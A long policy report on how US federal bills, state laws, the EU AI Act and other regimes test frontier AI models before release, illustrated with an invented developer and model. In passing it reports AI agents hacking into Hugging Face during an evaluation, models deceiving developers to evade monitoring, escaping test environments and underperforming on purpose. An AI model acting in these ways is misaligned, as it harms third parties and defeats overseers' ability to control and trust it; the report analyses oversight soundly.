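Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published a bill in July 2026 that would require developers to give the NSA access to their models for testing, but would not require them to act on the results. The bill uses the word "voluntary" to describe the security guidance that the NSA would offer after testing, not the access requirement.

The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would require a provider to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 calendar days before putting it on the market. If Larkfield planned to release Heron on 1 March, it would have to give the center access by 8 February. That access would have to include Heron's weights and the configuration files and software needed to run it.

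Having the weights would let the NSA run Heron on its own classified computers and train it further to draw out hidden abilities. Larkfield could not quietly limit the number of attempts or supply a weaker version through its website. But the agency would hold copies of the most valuable models from several companies, and foreign spies would want to steal them. The American AI Security Act, as MeriTalk describes it, requires access but does not specify a copy of the weights, so Commerce could perhaps let the NSA test on the developer's computers.

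Warner's bill defines a frontier model as one that performs very well, or could be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, economic security, or public health or safety. The bill has no computing threshold, so it would cover a small biological model that such a threshold might miss. But Larkfield might need to test Heron thoroughly just to find out whether the law applied.

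A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST would work out how to tell which abilities are dangerous enough. CISA, the NSA, NIST, and the Commerce and Treasury secretaries would each choose at least one member. The Commerce Secretary would add outside experts, including some affiliated with developers, and members would need top-secret clearances. Developers' staff know a lot about what models can do, but their employers would benefit from a narrow definition of a dangerous ability. The bill would therefore require members to disclose their interests publicly and abstain from votes that would directly and materially benefit them or their employers. An engineer from Larkfield could still vote on the general definition unless the board's own policy treated that as a direct benefit.

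The penalty is at least $100,000 a day, a tenth of the minimum in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. If Larkfield earned $10 billion a year, or about $27 million a day, the minimum would be less than 0.4 per cent of its daily revenue. A court could impose more, because neither bill sets a maximum.

Warner's penalty has a more serious weakness. Before suing, the Attorney General would have to notify the company and give it seven days to withdraw the model and let the NSA have it. A company that did both would have complied. Larkfield could release Heron without telling anyone, sell it until the notice arrived and then do both, apparently without paying a fine. The remedy would not work for an open-weight model, because nobody could withdraw the copies already downloaded.

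The daily fine runs for each day the model is available without the NSA's voluntary guidance, so a company that had broken the access rule would depend on the NSA to issue that guidance before the fine stopped growing. A company that gave access on time would not need the guidance and could launch after 21 days, whether or not the NSA had finished its evaluation. The bill does not require the agency to finish evaluating each model by any date.

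The bill's most original provision is a secure test-bed, run by the NSA, where operators of critical infrastructure and the companies that make their software could try an unreleased model on their own kinds of systems. A water company might learn that Heron could break into its pump controls and have a few weeks to defend them before criminals could try the same thing. Independent researchers could also use the test-bed, though the NSA could restrict their publications to protect classified and commercial information.

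Twenty-one days is a short time for a utility to find and repair a flaw in old equipment. The bill also needs updating, because it tells the NSA to use computing resources provided under Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump has revoked.

### The 2024 bill with a power to prohibit release

A group of senators introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act on 19 December 2024, days before that Congress ended, so it had no realistic chance of passing. It is still a useful model because it set out the steps by which a test could lead to a ban.

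Under the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024), a new office in the Commerce Department would have designed a standard evaluation, and the developer would have run it and submitted the results. The office could then have opened a 90-day review to compare the results with published grading standards. If it found that the developer had not done enough about a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risk, it could have prohibited release. It would have had to explain why, and the developer could have requested a second 90-day review.

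The bill defined the baseline for these tests as a person's ability to create such a threat without a covered frontier model, which is close to the definition of uplift that researchers now use. This baseline would have excluded Heron's competitors, so Larkfield's defence on day 24 would have failed. Excluding other frontier models clearly helps safety, because otherwise developers could excuse each new model by pointing to the last one. But the office might also have blocked a model that added no real danger.

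Letting the developer run the evaluation would have saved the government a lot of work, but a developer that wanted a low score could have done the tests half-heartedly. The office could have demanded more material during a review, though the text does not expressly allow it to run the model itself.

The office could have hired up to 50 people outside the normal civil-service rules, which would have let it offer salaries closer to those at AI companies. Eight agencies, including the NSA, CISA and the Energy Department, would each have had to lend it at least one employee for a year or more. The current bills would benefit from similar staffing provisions.

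### The FRONTIER Act

Other bills would leave most of the testing to developers and have private organisations check it. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July.

The bill would make developers of frontier models disclose details of them, plan for severe risks and report safety incidents. Outside reviewers called "independent verification organizations" would examine the companies (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In Heron's case, Larkfield would do the testing and an outside organisation would review its work. The value of that review would depend on how much the reviewers could see. An auditor who confirmed that Larkfield followed its plan would learn little about Heron if the plan called for weak tests.

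Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), giving someone a model mainly so that they can evaluate it does not count as deploying it, so a company could send Heron to CAISI or an auditor without triggering duties meant for a public launch. Reportable incidents include loss of control over a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it is exempt, which is sensible because a developer that looked hard for deception would otherwise have to report more incidents than one that didn't look.

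The Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that the same two members released on 4 June. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The sponsors split it up, and in July the Science Committee approved 11 of the resulting bills. None of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing there in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

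The June draft would have given CAISI a legal basis and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is about four times the high case in the earlier staffing estimate. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which now contains the provision for CAISI's legal basis, authorises a fifth as much as the draft.

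The sponsors now seem to disagree about state laws. The bill as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including outside audits. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a rewrite that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that no bill text had followed.

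Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Gottheimer and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a separate bill on that subject, the RSI Safety Act, on 24 November.

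### Drafts that would let officials stop a model

On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Developers would have to write safety frameworks, report incidents and let outsiders check their work. Officials could impose civil penalties and use emergency authority to stop a model that posed a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors are collecting comments before they write the bill.

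The outline's plan to place government evaluators inside the companies would give officials the earliest view of a new model. The evaluators could test Heron before Larkfield's own engineers began to rely on it. But an evaluator who spends two years in a company's offices would get to know its engineers well and may come to share their views. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, though they would know each company less well.

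In September three senators were negotiating a bill that would go at least as far: John Thune, then the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that their draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

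The senators had published no text by 14 September. They were still discussing how much power the government should have and disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Without that duty, officials might have the power to block Heron but have to rely on Larkfield's own evidence to decide whether to do so. Cruz said he was working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. The negotiations matter mainly because they showed that the Republican leader of the Senate was willing to discuss blocking a release.

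### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would create a shutdown power that applies later than any test. It would direct the Department of Homeland Security to require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop their systems, and would give the department 90 days to write the rules. Companies would have 15 days to report a serious incident. After consulting the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies, Homeland Security could order a company to slow its system down or switch it off. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day if the company ignored an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast.

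Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill with Moran on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. But the bill might not have covered that break-in. It applies to systems that a company offers to others, and to incidents outside red-teaming or other structured tests. The Hugging Face attack began during an evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Lieu and Moran could close this gap by extending the bill to any test that affects someone else's computers.

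The size limits create another gap. A system is covered if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and the company offering it earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If the revenue test applies to each system separately, a new model like Heron could not be covered in the year of its release, when people know least about it, because it would have earned nothing the year before.

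The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, so he will help set the House's agenda from January. He is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which may matter more for testing than the kill switch does.

### What the companies propose

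Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would require developers to test their frontier models, disclose the findings and accept independent evaluations. The government would have to go to court to stop a model. According to the Iranian Mehr News Agency's *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, which relays reports by Reuters and Politico, the government could halt a model only if it created a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from biological weapons, a cyberattack, or a model's escape from its developer's controls.

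Independent evaluators would periodically examine the companies and their models. The companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Even so, an evaluator who hoped to be hired again would have a reason to please the company. Having the Commerce Department assign evaluators to companies would largely remove that reason.

An evaluator who found an immediate danger would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the evaluation. Commerce could then ask a judge to halt the model. The draft expressly bars officials from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use on their own authority.

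Commerce shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by letter in June. Under this draft, it would instead have had to show a judge evidence of imminent and very large harm, and the narrow jailbreak that prompted the letter would almost certainly not have been enough.

Heron is a harder case for Anthropic's draft. A test before release might show that the model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus, but the novice would still need months, a laboratory and the intention to do it. A judge might well find the danger foreseeable but not imminent, and Heron would go on sale. If officials had to wait until someone was close to using a weapon, the test would lose most of its value as an early warning. Congress could keep the judge's review but drop the word "imminent" for biological weapons, or let officials delay a release for a week or two while the judge considered the evidence.

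The most important difference between Anthropic's draft and Gottheimer's bill is whom delay hurts. If the NSA is still testing Heron on day 40, Gottheimer's bill generally keeps the model off the market. Under Anthropic's draft, a model can stay on sale until the government persuades a judge, so delay favours the developer.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed that frontier companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and company laptops, New Jersey 101.5 reported. Anthropic said it would do this on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly made the same commitment. The arrangement resembles the SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators, except that the companies could end it at any time.

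OpenAI has also called for national rules. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed the company's blueprint in June and pointed out that a testing gate of this kind binds only as far as CAISI's capacity allows.

If a bill made release wait for a government review, CAISI's present staff would have to examine models less thoroughly or keep developers waiting whenever several models arrived at once. Gottheimer's bill gives the job to the NSA, which has far more money, but it allows a model to be released if the review is late. A company could sincerely support a required review and lose very little, as long as Congress underfunded the reviewers.

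### Prospects in the next Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November, with majorities that Lau and colleagues put at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Senate rules usually require 60 votes to end debate on a bill, so a testing law would need at least four Republican senators. If Trump vetoed it, Congress would need two-thirds of those voting in each chamber to override the veto. With every member voting and every Democrat in favour, an override would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans.

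Some Republicans might provide those votes. Hawley, Lawler, Maloy and Moran have all backed proposals in this area, and more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. But four sponsors are far fewer than the 31 Republicans who would have to vote against their own president. The Associated Press reports that Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry. The legislative framework that the White House published in March asked Congress to address issues such as child protection and electricity costs, and the AP's summary does not mention testing models.

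Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI when asked in October, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their committees' powers. Without a panel, a broad bill would again have to go through several committees. A narrow bill such as Gottheimer's would need to go through only two, which may be its main practical advantage.

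*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing uncertain under divided government. Lawmakers still disagree about whether a federal law should override stronger state rules, and the dispute has already strained the partnership behind the FRONTIER Act. Disclosure, transparency and outside audits look easiest to pass. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both the large developers and safety advocates already supported them. There is not yet comparable agreement on requiring developers to give the NSA a model before release.

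## What do American states require?

Laws in California, New York and Illinois require large AI developers to publish how they assess the dangers of their models, and Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit. None of these laws gives a state official the right to test a model. California's law has applied since January 2026, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois audits start a year later. Connecticut has a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal risk reporting, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

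The table sorts the main laws and proposals by what they would make a developer do.

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who examines the model | Obligation on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in September 2024 | The developer, with a yearly outside audit | Self-testing duty and release condition |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | The developer, by methods it chooses | Self-testing duty |
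| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The developer, by methods it chooses | Self-testing duty |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed; audits start in 2028 | The developer; an auditor checks its compliance | Self-testing duty |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | Signed in September 2026 | Nobody has to | None; the laws regulate auditors |
| California's recommendations of November 2026 | Proposal only | Private testers licensed by the state | Close to an access duty, with binding standards |

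### The bill that California's governor vetoed

SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, passed the California legislature in 2024. Before releasing one of the most expensive models, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable critical harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The developer would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and be able to shut the model down. The bill would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have judged this risk themselves, and the attorney general could have challenged their judgement in court.

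Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it targeted models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He also wanted evidence-based rules that could "keep pace with the technology itself", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry.

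Newsom was right that a size threshold misses small models, including some biological design tools. But the law he signed a year later also has a size threshold, so he probably cared more about how much a law required of developers than about which models it covered.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, applies to general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers of frontier models must still report incidents and publish basic facts about each model. However, the Act's civil penalties apply only to large developers, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

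A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also explain how the company reviews the results before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

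A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk must come from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The definition excludes information that is publicly available in a "substantially similar form", unless the source is another AI model. Larkfield, the invented developer, therefore couldn't excuse its model Heron by pointing to competitors' models. It could still argue that Heron only repeated textbooks, and a court might have to decide whether facts scattered over 30 papers are substantially similar to one clear set of instructions.

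SB 53 in effect requires developers to test their own models, but the duty is loose because they choose the tests. Larkfield could test only the public version of Heron and publish its 5 per cent score. If it had also found that Heron without safeguards gave novices real help, it would have to summarise that result at release, though it could redact details for public safety.

Releasing Heron would break the law only if Larkfield's own framework said it would not release a model with such a result. This rule makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives a company a reason to promise less. Larkfield can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

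The penalty under SB 53 is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. For a company that earns $10 billion a year, that is less than an hour's revenue. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) makes the more basic criticism that the state has no systematic way to check compliance, so it has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does protect employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation.

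### What the first year showed

The summer's break-ins exposed a gap in the rules on reporting incidents. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents took data from Hugging Face without physically hurting anyone, so OpenAI probably did not have to report the attack as a loss of control.

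Developers must also report a model that deceives them, on the same terms as in the FRONTIER Act. The exemption for tests designed to provoke deception might not have covered OpenAI's test, which was designed to measure hacking. Even so, the state would have had to prove both the deception and the added risk of catastrophe.

On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack. He alleged a public nuisance and a breach of the state's general unfair competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI responded that every major laboratory had identified the same problem. According to Bonk (2026), *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, the state is seeking $2,500 per violation, monitoring and secure test environments. Bonta's use of general laws is consistent with the view that SB 53 did not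 clearly cover what had happened.

OpenAI itself had asked California for a stricter law in August. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for attacks on other organisations' systems.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws. Companies choose their own safety practices and disclose them, and public bodies then check the claims. The study finds that risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed, such as models exploiting unknown software flaws, are now documented. It concludes that California needs stronger evaluation of models and more information about serious incidents. It treats some basic questions as unsettled, including how detailed the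 frameworks should be and which companies the rules should cover.

Since finishing their work on the study, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves show how few people specialise in this subject.

There is still little public information about the first year. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce annual summaries of the incidents it has reviewed until 1 January 2027, and the summaries will not name the companies.

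### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The act uses SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue. Developers must describe their safety measures "in detail" in their frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The companies will fund a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

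The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The negotiators removed this ban, which closely resembled the one in SB 1047, and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* argues that the states' strictest proposals have generally failed, while more moderate ones have become law.

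### Must an Illinois auditor attack the model?

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The act requires developers to be audited, but the auditor only has to check whether the developer has complied with the law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first state law to require such an audit. The laws in California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*).

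Large developers must file a disclosure statement from 2027. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material departures and assess the company's internal controls. The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The audit team must have technical expertise in frontier model safety, but the text doesn't require it to run the model or try to defeat its safeguards.

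If Larkfield promised in its framework only to run the 100-question test on the public version and get a senior manager's signature, the auditor could confirm both and give the company a clean report. The audit also happens once a year, so Heron might have been on sale for months before anyone outside the company read the file.

Such an audit would still catch a company that skipped its promised tests or ignored their results. If Larkfield had promised to let outside experts attack every model, the auditor would have to check whether it had. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A company that skips the audit risks the same maximum fines as in New York.

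### California's rules for auditors

California is regulating AI auditors before it requires anyone to hire one. AB 1405, one of two laws Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires anyone who audits an AI system's internal controls for compliance with state law to register with the state from 2029. Auditors can't check their own earlier work. They also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company.

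SB 813 creates a voluntary state credential for "independent verification organizations", which assess AI systems for safety and risk. Neither law requires developers to get an audit, but an audit can help a company limit its liability if its AI causes harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to meet some of the laws' deadlines about a year early.

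Registered auditors would still depend on contracts with the companies they evaluate. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, raised this conflict of interest in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluator METR, told a state Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories.

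### The proposals of November 2026

On 18 November 2026 California Governor Newsom presented recommendations that would go much further than any state law so far. The recommendations, which are not law, would have the state set minimum safety standards and require every large developer to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

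Private organisations licensed by the state would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that, to protect these organisations' independence, California would also consider assigning them to companies itself. The deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, and developers would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt.

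This comes close to an access duty, because Larkfield would have to open Heron to testers it might not have chosen. It could also work as a release condition. Wiblin, a podcast host campaigning for the plan, says in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would have to prove their compliance, and that a court could stop a company from developing its models further until it did. Wiblin acknowledges that there are too few qualified evaluators to examine every laboratory in depth.

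State officials could also order a company to shut a model down if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect at once, and the company could then ask a court to suspend it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Anthropic's draft federal bill would require the government to persuade a judge first. California's approach is safer in a real emergency, but a company could lose many customers to a mistaken order before a judge heard the case. As under Anthropic's draft, the power would probably not apply to Heron, because the danger would not be imminent. The minimum standards would matter more for a model like that, if they specified how well its safeguards had to withstand attack.

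Another proposal would let the state limit how much computing power a company uses for AI systems that develop other AI systems. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has welcomed the report. According to Wiblin, he mentioned the standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown power, but not this limit.

The legislature returns on 7 December. Companies could challenge a law based on the plan as a restriction on free speech or an attempt to regulate business outside California, and Congress could override it. A law passed in the ordinary way in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to make it effective immediately. Becerra could also call a special session, where a law could pass by simple majority and take effect about three months after the session ended.

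## What do the European Union, China and Britain require?

The European Union requires developers of the most powerful AI models to test them, and its officials can demand access to run their own tests. China requires a security assessment before a chatbot is released to the public, mainly to control what it tells people. Britain has no testing law, but its AI Security Institute examines leading models before release with the companies' permission.

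### Which models the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This risk is specific to the most capable models and could spread widely, harming public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act.

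A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. It can argue that the model is an exception, for example because it turned out much less capable than its training would suggest. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities are comparable to those of models above it. That partly answers Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047 that a size limit misses dangerous small models. But a tool that only designs DNA sequences would probably still not be covered, because it is hardly a general-purpose model.

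The duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the European market, wherever the company is based and even if it publishes the model's weights. Larkfield, the invented American developer, could avoid the duties by keeping its model Heron off the European market.

### The duty to test

*Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers of these models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to conduct and document adversarial testing. Developers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

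The reference to the state of the art makes this duty stricter than the American state laws, which let developers choose their tests. If Larkfield tested only the public version of Heron and reported a score of 5 per cent, the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, could object that competent testers also remove the safeguards. Larkfield would also have to act on the result. If it learned that Heron could help a novice grow a dangerous virus and sold the model unchanged, it would probably breach the duty to reduce the risk, however good its records were.

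The Act does not set out the protocols. Methods in the field change every few months, so companies and officials could argue for a long time about what counts as the state of the art. Much therefore depends on the more detailed Code of Practice.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The voluntary Code appeared in July 2025. The Commission has confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, which lists Anthropic among the signatories. *Article 55* requires a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard to show the Commission that its own method is adequate. Meta, which declined to sign in 2025, has the same legal duties as Anthropic but has to make its own case for how it meets them.

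Signatories to the Code's safety chapter agree to examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. Their testers should try as hard to draw out a model's abilities as a realistic attacker would, and guard against a model that underperforms on purpose. The testers need enough time and computing power, and suitable access to the model, which can include access to a version without safeguards. A company that followed these instructions properly would avoid most weak elicitation.

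The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators in addition to the company's own testers. A company is exempt if it can show that the new model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified. Evaluators are scarce, so the second exemption matters in practice. The company also picks the evaluator, so the conflict of interest that worries California's legislators exists in Europe too.

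Each signatory decides in advance how much risk it will accept and promises not to release a model that exceeds that limit. It then explains its decision in a report to the AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on sale. This works like a release condition, except that the company sets the standard and judges whether it has met it. Larkfield might set its limit at "serious help to a novice making a pandemic virus", find that Heron exceeds the limit without safeguards, and conclude that its filter brings the risk back within it. The AI Office could dispute that conclusion but would need good evidence about the filter.

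### How the Commission can test a model itself

The AI Office can get that evidence by running its own tests. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can do so when the information a developer has supplied is not enough to show whether the developer is complying with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026 to advise on matters including evaluation methods, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

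Suppose Larkfield puts Heron on sale in Europe on 1 March, and the AI Office doubts its claims about the filter. The Office would probably first ask for Larkfield's test records, because it needs reliable information before it can use its other powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to request information the foundation of the enforcement system. If the records were insufficient, the Office would consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and the Commission could then demand access to Heron. The demand would have to state the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

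The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what the Commission can ask for, including ordinary access over the internet, the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must remove technical limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation. If Larkfield's own staff used a version of Heron without safeguards, the company could hardly offer the Commission only the public version. The rules don't expressly require a developer to build a version without safeguards if none exists, but the Commission's testers could try to make one from the weights.

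These powers have been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They go further than anything in the current American bills. Senator Warner's bill would give the NSA the weights, but it doesn't mention the access employees have to a company's internal systems.

The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. Otherwise Larkfield could read the questions, learn what the testers suspected and train Heron to answer differently. But staff also use logs to notice when a model has got out of its test environment, and the break-ins of summer 2026 showed how damaging it is to notice late. If the Commission turned off Larkfield's monitoring during a hacking test, it would need equally good monitoring of its own. The regulation allows the Commission to use this power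 only as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation, but it sets no rules for containing the model.

The Commission may struggle to find people to test the models. It can appoint outside experts, but when it judges their independence it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. Many people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a company that makes one. The rule does not automatically exclude them, but the developer can object to an expert it considers unsuitable. The Commission can also choose members of the Scientific Panel directly, which would save time in an urgent case.

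### What follows a bad result

A developer does not need the Commission's approval before putting a model on sale. If the Commission's evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. A company that ignores such a request risks a fine. The developer can instead offer its own remedy, and the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

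The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a maximum fine of 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches of the testing duty, misleading answers and refusals to give access. A company with revenue of $10 billion a year could be fined up to $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation of SB 53. The Commission must take the Code's commitments into account when it sets the amount, which gives companies a reason to sign the Code. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

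Before it can fine a company, the Commission has to send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act. This is the nearest European equivalent to the letter with which the US Commerce Department shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although the Commission would have to point to an apparent breach and Commerce gave no reasons.

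A company might challenge such an order by arguing that the articles on evaluations, measures and fines do not mention interim bans. An implementing regulation is supposed to fill in the details of a law, and judges could decide that a power to ban a product is more than a detail. The order would be more likely to survive a challenge if the Commission used the power only briefly and after a clear test result.

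A recall would come too late for an open-weight model. The rules don't prevent the Commission from requesting access before launch if the developer has already notified it of the model. But they set no fixed review period like the 30 days in Gottheimer's bill, so the Commission would have to act quickly on its own initiative.

### The first months of enforcement

Developers have had to comply with the rules since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In May 2026, before those powers began, governments were alarmed by Anthropic's Mythos model. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access to the model, while Britain's institute, which has no legal powers, had already tested it. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* concluded that European regulators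 depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. A Commission spokesman would not say whether it had asked for access to Mythos, so Anthropic may never have refused.

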